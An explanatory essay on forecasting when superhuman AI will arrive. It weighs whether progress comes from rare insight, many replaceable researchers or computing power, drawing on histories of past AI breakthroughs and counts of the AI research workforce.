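# Who will make the next AI breakthroughs, and what that implies for when superhuman AI arrives

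## Why it matters to a forecast who makes the breakthroughs

One of the oldest and widest forecasts for human-level AI came from John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field. In the early 1970s, he argued that human-level AI would need a major stroke of genius, possibly more than one, and concluded that it would take between five and five hundred years. He gave the same range three decades later in a set of lecture slides (McCarthy, 2004). He added that bigger neural networks and a thousandfold gain in computer speed would not be enough, and that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

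Forecasters call an estimate of this kind a timeline. It is usually a probability distribution over dates, though people often quote only the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Timelines can change a lot in a short time. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It) gives the example of Metaculus, a prediction website. In 2021, its users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. Their collective estimate moved to 2037 a year later and to 2033 the year after that.

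Forecasters also have to define the kind of AI whose arrival they are predicting. Superhuman AI means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that beats every human at Go, does not qualify because it only plays board games. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that did ordinary office work only as well as a typical worker, but so cheaply that it took over most of that work, could be transformative without being superhuman.

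### Grind and insight

McCarthy's range was wide because he believed the remaining work depended on insight. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish claims that AI requires "grind", meaning a great deal of labour and money, from claims that it requires "insight", meaning an unexpected idea that opens up the field. People predict grind fairly well. Video game studios, for example, often miss their release dates, but seldom by an absurd amount, even though the work is creative. Insight is much harder to date, so forecasts of it need far larger error bars.

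The range of likely dates for human-level AI can depend heavily on whether progress requires one big idea or many small steps, even if the average wait is the same. Suppose that wait is ten years. If it depends on a single idea that is equally likely to turn up in any month, the 80% range runs from about one year to 23 years. If it instead consists of a hundred small steps, each taking about five weeks on average and each as unpredictable for its length as the single idea, lucky and unlucky steps mostly cancel, and the range shrinks to roughly nine to eleven years. Real forecasts never get that narrow, because a mistake about the general speed of research affects every step at once.

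Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as their example of an insight whose date nobody could predict. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. Probably no method available in 2012 would have predicted that date. The proof also somewhat blurs the distinction between insight and grind, since an AI system may be able to supply insights to anyone who pays for enough computing time.

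Assuming that steady work will be enough to reach human-level AI doesn't by itself make a forecast better. Armstrong and Sotala accept such forecasts only when the forecaster has argued that no new insight is needed, and they found that people who predicted human-level AI from faster computers often skipped that argument. In their collection of 95 past timelines, expert predictions were commonly fifty years apart and looked much like those of non-experts.

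Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about the future of AI are fundamentally more about how technological change happens than about the technology itself. That seems right for much of the disagreement over when superhuman AI will arrive. People in that debate rely on roughly three views of how research works, though few hold any of them in pure form.

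### A few exceptional people

In McCarthy's own picture, a handful of exceptional people make the breakthroughs. A breakthrough is a new idea or method that lets AI systems do what more of the old methods would not have achieved at the time. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a long review of the evidence by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a recent example. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on a set of science questions written for people with doctorates. In 2024, OpenAI trained a later model of the same family to reason, by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. The resulting model, o1, got 70% of the questions right, about the level of the human specialists.

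Some breakthroughs are large enough to start a new paradigm, a broad approach to building AI that most researchers then work within. Examples include deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and large language models, which grew out of deep learning.

Some researchers may be much more likely than others to make breakthroughs, and the usual explanation is research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Given two promising methods and the budget to test one, a researcher with good taste more often picks the one that works.

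If breakthroughs depend on exceptional research taste that few people have, adding a thousand ordinary researchers would bring superhuman AI only slightly closer. Chance would matter a lot, because the person who would have had the key idea might fall ill, go into finance, or work at a company that gives the project no computers. The forecast would then be wide, with some chance of superhuman AI next year and a long tail of much later dates.

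Older forecasts show that tail clearly. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, compared forecasting models published up to 2022. One extrapolated the historical rate of major insights from researchers and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2060, with a median date after 3000. Another estimated how much computation a brain-like system would need and when that would become affordable, and gave a 10% chance by 2031, with a median of 2052. These forecasts are old, but Epoch AI's explanation of the gap still holds: the long tails most likely represent futures in which several unforeseen breakthroughs have to come first.

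The profits at stake in AI are a good reason to doubt that the field is still waiting for a lone genius. *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, an essay that takes the possibility of a sudden breakthrough seriously, concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see a sudden advance that somebody could have made many years earlier. The exceptions it gives are wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. When many people could get rich from an idea, somebody usually finds it soon after it becomes findable. This was a weak consideration in 1972, when AI was a small academic field, but it is a strong one now that frontier AI brings in around $100 billion a year.

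Even McCarthy did not think genius would be enough. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* recounts his 1978 joke that the job would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects, the last of which is a matter of organisation and money.

### Many replaceable researchers

Suppose instead that researchers are largely replaceable, so that if one had not found an idea, another would have found it within months. Progress then depends on how many people are looking for ideas.

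80,000 Hours describes much of AI progress as closer to engineering than to intellectual breakthrough. It notes that fundamental advances such as deep learning have come roughly once a decade, but that in recent years researchers have found a new source of improvement about every one or two years, each time an earlier one began to run out. It attributes this to researchers noticing when a method is yielding less and looking for another. People do this as their job at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

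In this picture, the date depends on the number of researchers, but they find the easy ideas first, so a constant rate of progress takes an ever larger workforce. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues that in the past, fields have added researchers about as fast as their problems got harder, so the gaps between advances have stayed about the same. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so Alexander expects the next gap to be shorter, if anything. He thinks even someone who believes that large language models are a dead end should put a 25% chance on a replacement within three to five years.

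The research workforce cannot keep growing this fast, and 80,000 Hours expects growth to slow in the early 2030s unless AI systems can do the researchers' work by then. The chance of success per year is therefore highest while the workforce and its computing power are growing fastest, and it falls afterwards. 80,000 Hours puts very roughly 40% on transformative systems within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that produces them before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including decades of waiting. Someone who shared McCarthy's view would have no reason to expect the yearly chance to fall after 2030, because a stroke of genius could come as easily in 2040 as in 2028.

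The weak point is the assumption that researchers are replaceable. A headcount is of little use to a forecaster if a hundred people out of many thousands do most of the important work, or if the newest entrants are weaker than their predecessors.

### Computing power

In the last picture, computing power ("compute") determines how fast AI advances. Researchers find the methods that work at whatever scale the current generation of chips allows, and they could not have found them much earlier because they could not have run the tests.

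There is a lot of recent evidence for this. In 2019, GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a few paragraphs. 80,000 Hours attributes the leap from there to GPT-4 mainly to applying far more compute to the same techniques. In 2004, McCarthy ruled out this approach of running bigger neural networks on faster computers. He clearly underestimated what scale could do, though he was partly right, since both models also rely on a new idea, a 2017 network design called the transformer.

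Compute also matters to research because labs need it to test ideas. Experiment compute is the computing power a lab can use for such tests, as opposed to serving users or final training runs. For example, a team might train twenty small models, half with a new training method and half without, to see whether the method works. Forecasters have included experiment compute as an input in their models of AI research for some years, according to the account of earlier work in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

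In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) left researchers out of their main model and made experiment compute the only input to better algorithms. They measured progress by the length of software task, in human working time, that AI agents complete half the time, and found that if growth in compute halves, growth in task length halves too. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, their model predicts that agents will reach tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029. For agents that must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

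A timeline of this kind depends on chip factories, power stations and investors' willingness to keep funding AI, and very little on any individual scientist. It can still be short. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, extrapolates current growth in compute and algorithms with only eight parameters. In the median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032, and the model doesn't assume that AI ever acquires superhuman research taste.

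Alexander's essay suggests that if the present methods stalled, the frontier labs would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, then give the most successful one all the compute they had built up for its predecessor. Scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and a successor could skip most of that work.

It is hard to tell from past data whether progress depends on compute or on headcount. Whitfill and colleagues assume, without testing it, that compute is the only input. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model and find that the forecast stays the same if labour and compute grow at similar rates. AI companies have been buying chips and hiring people at the same time, so we would expect a smooth curve of progress in either case. We could tell the difference only if one input slowed and the other did not, as might happen in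 a chip shortage or after a sudden loss of researchers.

### Four questions about the researchers

People arguing about who will make the next breakthroughs tend to conflate four questions: how many researchers there are, how unequal their contributions are, where they work, and whether they are already in the field. McCarthy, for example, wrote in his 2004 slides that the work ahead "needs someone young, smart, knowledgeable, and independent of the fashions in AI." The word "smart" is a claim about how unequal researchers' contributions are, "young" suggests a newcomer, and "independent of the fashions in AI" suggests someone outside the large research groups of the day.

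The answers can vary separately. A field can double in size while the same twenty people go on producing its main ideas. If those twenty all leave large companies for new ones, breakthroughs happen in different places but are spread just as unequally among researchers. If Anyone Builds It's *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* says that AI may need more insights as important as those behind its past advances, but that researchers already in the field will probably find them. That could be true whether ten of them do the work or ten thousand. The generation matters to the forecast because if a missing insight has to come from someone who is now fifteen, the wait is probably at least a decade.

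| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What it changes in a timeline |
|---|---|---|
| How many researchers are there? | Workforce data; models of how people and compute produce progress | The speed of progress, and when it slows |
| How unequal are their contributions? | History of past breakthroughs; deaths and departures of leading scientists; pay and investment | The width of the forecast, and how far one person can shift it |
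| Where do they work? | Workforce data by employer and country; funding of new companies | Which local shocks, such as a law or a company's collapse, could cause delay |
| Are they already in the field? | Careers of past discoverers; surveys; estimates of how long missing breakthroughs will take | Whether to add years for newcomers to train |

All four questions are about humans, and they may not matter for long. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 the forecasters of the AI Futures Project came to expect an AI able to take over AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. Their largest piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In the view Mowshowitz describes, humans are still needed because they have better ideas and research taste.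 Mowshowitz himself puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below half. Naam is more skeptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI systems handle real research tasks much less well than such forecasts assume, and that the gap has been growing. If the AI Futures Project is right, nearly everyone who will make the last human breakthroughs is already at work, and a forecaster can ignore the next generation. But the supply of human researchers could matter well into the 2030s if Naam is right.

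## Who made the past breakthroughs in AI

Fairly small teams produced most of the breakthroughs behind today's AI systems. The table covers six of them, from the method used to train neural networks since the 1980s to the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Its counts of authors and leading contributors come from the original papers and announcements.

| Breakthrough | Main contributors | Where | Career stage | Computing power | Time to wide use |
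|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 3 | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, US | Mostly mid-career academics | Ordinary laboratory computers | 16 years from the first known description (1970) to the paper that made it popular |
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 | University of Toronto, Canada | Two graduate students and their professor | Two gaming graphics cards for under a week | About two years |
| Transformer (2017) | 8 | Google, US | From an intern to a veteran engineer | Eight data-centre chips for three and a half days | One to two years among researchers |
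| Large-scale language-model training (2018–2020) | 4 on the first GPT, 31 on GPT-3 | OpenAI, US | Mostly early-career | About 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 | About four years |
| Learning from human feedback (2017–2022) | 6 in 2017, 20 in 2022 | OpenAI, US, and DeepMind, UK | Mixed | Under 2% of GPT-3's training compute | About five years |
| Reasoning models (2024–2025) | 21 at OpenAI, 18 at DeepSeek | US and China | Mixed, many early-career | 512 chips for DeepSeek's version, on top of an existing model | Months |

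### From backpropagation to ChatGPT

Backpropagation is how a neural network with several layers learns from its mistakes. A computer compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how a small change in each connection would affect the error. It then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error.

Control engineers used mathematics closely related to backpropagation in the 1950s. *Backstory of backpropagation* traces the method's history from there. Seppo Linnainmaa described it in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, as a way to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos developed it in 1971 but couldn't get it published until around 1982, the year David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered it. Rumelhart's colleague Geoffrey Hinton at first told him why it wouldn't work, then spent more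 than a year on a rival method. When Hinton later asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation, all ten students declined. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature* in 1986, after which its use spread.

The first generation of neural-network researchers missed backpropagation. Bernard Widrow spent years in the 1960s trying to train networks with two layers. His artificial neurons switched abruptly between two outputs, as most people then thought real neurons did. This left no useful slope, so he couldn't use calculus to work out how to adjust the network. Researchers didn't need better computers to see that a gradual switch would solve this, although better computers would have made the solution more convincing.

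AlexNet showed what backpropagation could do with more data and faster chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the network in ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs label photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants were using similar networks.

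The transformer solved a speed problem. The best language systems at the time, LSTMs, processed a sentence one word at a time, so engineers couldn't easily spread the work across many chips. The transformer compares all the words with each other at once, using attention, a mechanism that Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced in 2014. Eight people developed the transformer and described themselves as equal contributors, including Aidan Gomez, an undergraduate intern, and Noam Shazeer, who had joined Google in 2000.

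OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next word in more and more text. Alec Radford, who led its first two papers on this, had no doctorate. GPT-3, in 2020, was about 1,500 times the size of the first GPT and was the first of these breakthroughs that an ordinary university group could not have afforded.

Learning from human feedback made these models useful to the public. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the second network rates highly. Six researchers demonstrated this on games and simulated robots in 2017. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

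A few researchers contributed to more than one breakthrough. Hinton worked on backpropagation and AlexNet. Sutskever worked on AlexNet and the GPT models, and OpenAI lists him among the 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, its first reasoning model. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 paper on human feedback and the GPT-3 paper. If researchers were interchangeable, this overlap would be surprising in a field of thousands. Access explains part of it, because anyone at OpenAI in 2020 had a much better chance of working on a breakthrough than an equally able person elsewhere. But Sutskever's work on AlexNet is harder to explain by access, since he was a student with two graphics cards at the time.

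### Multiple discovery

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more scientists or inventors independently, and often simultaneously, arrive at a similar theory or invention (Ione, *Multiple Discovery*, 1999). In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 examples, including calculus and the telephone. They took these as evidence that inventions come when the knowledge they depend on exists, regardless of who is working at the time.

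Robert Merton, an American sociologist of science, went further in 1961. He argued that even when a discovery has a single discoverer, others would usually have made it too, but they dropped the project once they saw the result in print. Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, had made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently. Merton concluded that a great scientist does alone what several lesser ones would otherwise have done between them, which implies that losing a genius delays many discoveries but doesn't prevent any.

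Lists of examples show that multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* collects attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a roughly 2.5% risk of being beaten over the whole project. In structural biology, where a central database records unpublished results, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, an abandoned idea has a 54% to 67% chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years.

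That describes average papers, which few people race to finish, so it is a poor guide to AI breakthroughs. New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big.

AI breakthroughs mostly fit the pattern of several people making the same discovery independently. Backpropagation is a clear example. Rumelhart, one of its discoverers, counted at least three independent discoveries, and Yann LeCun in Paris and David Parker in the United States published versions in 1985. Before AlexNet, a Swiss group under Dan Cireşan and Jürgen Schmidhuber had won image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks trained on graphics cards.

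No other group is known to have invented the transformer itself. A team at Facebook published a different solution to the same problem a month earlier, using layers of local filters that also process a whole sentence in parallel. The transformer beat it on translation.

Several groups reached the main ideas of large-scale language modelling independently. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed in 2017 that a model's error falls predictably with more data, three years before OpenAI's better-known paper on the subject. In early 2018, months before OpenAI released the first GPT, two other American teams published ways to reuse a pre-trained language model. Only OpenAI was willing to spend so much on the idea, but within about a year of GPT-3, Huawei in China and Naver in South Korea had announced models of its size.

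Learning from human feedback is the weakest example of a breakthrough made independently by more than one group. Academics had trained simple programs from human ratings in the late 2000s, but Anthropic, the company that followed OpenAI most closely in applying the method to large models, was founded by former OpenAI staff, some of whom had worked on the original research.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

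Reasoning models are the best recent test, because a company on another continent matched the result within months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes a cheap reinforcement-learning method for mathematics, called GRPO |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview of R1 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and its method; Moonshot AI, also Chinese, publishes a similar one the same week |
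| February 2025 | Open-source groups are working to reproduce R1 |

About ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek (2024) reported that its own preview model performed at the same level on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

OpenAI had announced that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, or training by reward, but it did not publish the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a method in full. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks which are correct. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model gets no human examples of reasoning to copy, and the program rewards only correct answers and a required layout. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first version's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

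DeepSeek's speed has three possible explanations. It could have copied OpenAI's outputs, developed its own method after learning that the goal was reachable, or already been close to reaching it independently.

Copying OpenAI's outputs probably explains little of R1's success. DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages containing many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, couldn't rule that out completely, but he told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other labs' replications suggest the recipe works without OpenAI's reasoning. In February 2025, while attempts to reproduce R1 were under way, he told Fortune (2025) that he expected several groups to learn how to train such models within months.

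The dates support a mixture of the other two explanations. DeepSeek had its training method seven months before o1 appeared, so it cannot have taken the method from o1. But it had not shown that the method could produce long chains of reasoning at this level. Every lab learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which made an expensive experiment much less risky. DeepSeek therefore seems to have used its own method to reach a goal that OpenAI had shown was reachable, so R1 is weaker evidence for true multiple discovery than the ten-week gap suggests.

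Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning started to work because base models had only recently become good enough to solve some problems unaided. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. From about 2024, any lab with a good base model could try the method, and several did.

DeepSeek's breakthrough appears to have come from a small core of researchers. The company's paper lists 18 core contributors and credits two of them, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with jointly showing that rewarding correct answers was enough to bring out long reasoning. A third, Junxiao Song, proposed the GRPO algorithm. The reinforcement learning cost only $294,000 and, according to Heise's *Deepseek-R1*, ran on 512 chips. But the base model had cost another $6 million or so, and neither figure includes failed experiments or the price of the hardware.

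How experienced these people were is unclear. DeepSeek's founder said in an interview, quoted in UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, that recent graduates filled most core technical posts. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, call this misleading. The median DeepSeek author in their data had 249 citations, against 338 for the median contributor to OpenAI's o1 report, but scored slightly higher on a measure of consistent output. However, their database probably merges people who share a name, since it places one current DeepSeek author at a children's hospital in Boston. Their finding that more than half of the DeepSeek authors had studied and worked only in China looks more reliable.

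### How much later without the discoverers

Suppose that the eight authors of the transformer paper had all gone into other work. One way to put a rough limit on the damage is to ask how far behind the field would have fallen if nobody had ever found a replacement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and LSTMs and compared them. They estimated that, at the computing budgets of 2017, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute to do equally well. Budgets for notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 77-fold shortfall takes

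log 77 / log 4.1 ≈ 3.1 years

to make up. Earlier estimates of the transformer's advantage, between 20-fold and 60-fold, give 2.1 to 2.9 years. The advantage grows with scale, so by 2023 the lag would have been about four years.

Somebody would very likely have found a replacement before then. Attention had been public since 2014, Facebook had just published a rival parallel design, and anyone who built a faster translation system stood to profit. A reasonable guess is a delay of about one year, with an 80% range of three months to three years. The upper end allows for the possibility that the field would have overlooked the idea, as it did backpropagation. Labs could have scaled up the replacement quickly on chips they already owned, though they might have owned fewer, because LSTMs would have given investors less reason to pay for chips.

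If OpenAI had never built o1, it seems most likely that reasoning models would have arrived three to nine months later, though a delay of two years is possible. DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and Moonshot all had capable models or relevant methods by late 2024. If each had a 30% chance of discovering how to build reasoning models in any six months, independently of the others, the median delay would be three months, with a one-in-ten chance of more than ten months. At 15% each, the median would be six months, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 21 months. These percentages are guesses, and the labs were not independent, since their researchers read the same papers and could have dismissed the same idea.

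Both estimates are much shorter than the decades that separate many timelines. They suggest that losing one brilliant team would usually delay superhuman AI by a few months to about two years, if other well-equipped teams want the same result.

### What the cases leave out

Any such list of breakthroughs reflects hindsight. Scott Alexander's list on Astral Codex Ten includes a multi-layer network from 1967 but leaves out backpropagation. It also dates learning from human feedback to 2022, when it reached chatbots, rather than to the 2017 paper. Such choices change the gaps between breakthroughs, which some forecasters use to predict the next one. Lists of breakthroughs also leave out failures. Hinton's rival to backpropagation, the Boltzmann machine, was slow and never became the standard way to train networks, though he later called it the nicest piece of theory he would ever do. Studying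 only successes would make his research taste look better than it was.

Credit tends to go to people who are already famous, which Merton called the Matthew effect. Almost nobody cited Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s. *Backstory of backpropagation* also finds an early form of residual connections, which let information skip layers and are now standard in large networks, in a 1962 book by Frank Rosenblatt. Counting well-known names therefore probably underestimates how many people the progress depended on. In recent cases, it is hard to tell who had the idea, because frontier labs publish less and list their many contributors alphabetically.

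Case histories also miss thousands of small improvements that no one thinks of as breakthroughs. If those account for most of the progress, the people in the table matter less than they seem to.

### A few large innovations or many small ones

Older evidence suggested that algorithms improve in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace of fields such as chess programs and physics simulation, where improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Language models seemed to fit that pattern. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach the same performance had halved roughly every eight months, so that models in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less than in 2012.

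Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced that gain. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Everything they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold at that scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

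They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, while the smaller improvements stayed about the same. Extending those trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain:

| Innovation | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 | 3.7-fold |
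| The other innovations combined | 2.6-fold |

These gains multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two largest innovations together account for 88%.

Taken at face value, this strongly supports the view that a few people matter enormously. It also means that most of the transformer's benefit came years after its invention, as companies trained larger models, so its eight inventors share the credit with those who paid for the chips.

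The extrapolation is the weak point because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the researchers inferred gains at budgets about 100,000 times larger than those they tested, relying largely on one paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the separate possibility that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because the industry was heading that way. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

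Better training data explains much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They tested only small models, and they caution that much design work goes into making large training runs possible, which their measure doesn't capture.

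In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and by early 2026 a hobbyist program called nanochat could train a comparable model for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips. This split is a plausible guess. Much of the work on data and tuning is trying many options and keeping what helps, which many competent people can share.

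*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, proprietary methods matter more, and small developers would have needed up to 61 times as much compute to match what some other developers achieved. The study probably overstates the role of compute somewhat. It treats Meta's Llama 2 as the best model of its first period, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4. It also largely predates reasoning models. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and got 18 months of gains from further training alone.

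The evidence best supports the view that past progress in AI came from a few large ideas and many routine improvements. Gundlach and colleagues warn that if a large idea depends on scale, it can look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Krizhevsky needed only two graphics cards to see that AlexNet worked, but someone with an equally good idea today might need a frontier lab's computers to test it.

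## How many AI researchers there are, where they work and how fast their number grows

Few of the people who work on AI can use a frontier lab's computers. The share depends on who counts as an AI researcher, and the available counts range from a few hundred people to more than a million.

### From a million people to a few hundred

The widest count comes from *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of how workers with AI skills move between companies. It searched a large employment database for AI-related words in job titles and descriptions, and found about 1.2 million people who had held a matching job between 2010 and 2023. Many of them presumably apply existing tools at a bank or an online shop and will never change how anyone builds AI. It is also unclear where they live. The study describes its data as American, but the 1.2 million are only about 0.2% of the people in the database,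 which implies a total of some 600 million, far more than live in the United States.

A narrower count includes only people who have produced something public. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies AI "authors and inventors" from outputs such as papers, datasets and new models. In 2025 Zeki found 220,520 of them in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries listed have about 523,000 in total. China is not among them, so the world total must be much higher.

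Most of these people probably don't work on making general-purpose AI more capable. Their most common specialisms include healthcare, image processing and software engineering. Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference that Stanford HAI tracks, may better indicate how many people follow the core research closely. It reached 26,380 in 2025, including online participants.

Each frontier lab is smaller still. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Many of Anthropic's employees do not do research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the jobs that labs were advertising in March 2026. Research made up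 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. Advertised jobs are a poor guide to existing staff, because one listing can lead to ten hires or none, and a lab that filled its research teams early would now advertise mostly for other work.

The lowest estimate in circulation is that only a few hundred people in the world can train a leading model. People in the industry often repeat it, but usually without a count or a definition to support it. It is plausible if "can" means "has recently done so in a central role". OpenAI named 21 foundational contributors to o1, and DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1. Stanford HAI lists 20 organisations that released notable models in 2025, and 20 central people at each would make 400.

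If "can" means "could learn to within a year, at a lab with enough computers and experienced colleagues", the number is probably in the thousands. This second number matters more to a forecast because it determines how quickly a lab could replace the people it lost.

### Why staff counts differ

Sources often disagree about how many people work at the same lab. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a public database, takes its figures from company statements and press reports. These figures are meant to cover full-time, permanent staff and exclude part-time data contractors. Commercial data firms, which also use online profiles and surveys, often give higher numbers. Many figures are also old. A press report may repeat a number from months earlier, and Epoch AI adjusts for this in some of its calculations by assuming that staff kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

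Comparing one lab with another is even harder. For Google, Epoch AI counts the staff of Google DeepMind, but people elsewhere in Google do some of the lab's support work. OpenAI's headcount, by contrast, includes its recruiters and salespeople. The Google count may also miss AI researchers who work outside Google DeepMind. Outsourcing distorts the numbers too. In March 2026, according to Denain and Hutcheson, xAI was advertising 27 jobs preparing human data for training, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated jobs of that kind and mostly pay other firms for the work.

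Growth rates are more reliable if the source counts the same way each time. Anthropic's two figures come from one filing and imply growth of about 2.7 times a year. The company grew even faster when it was smaller. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reported that Anthropic's staff rose from 85 to 300 during 2023, and that OpenAI's rose from 375 in February of that year to 770.

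No company can keep growing 2.7-fold a year for long. At that rate, Anthropic would have roughly 750,000 employees by September 2031. It also may not want that many. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai) reports that Anthropic told investors that employees who use several AI agents can do work that would traditionally have needed larger teams.

Total staff can also grow much faster than research staff. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of Anthropic's employees did research at the end of 2024, and that 12% of those who joined later did. The number of researchers would then have risen from about 380 to 900, growing by a factor of 1.6 a year while total staff grew by a factor of 2.7.

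The field as a whole grows still more slowly, because labs hire many of their researchers from each other and from universities. A researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic increases Anthropic's headcount but not the world total. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of 9% a year, with only 6.3% in the final year. Publication counts are an imperfect proxy for the number of researchers, and frontier labs now publish less of their work. But applying Anthropic's growth rate to the whole field will badly overestimate the number of new researchers.

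### The United States and China

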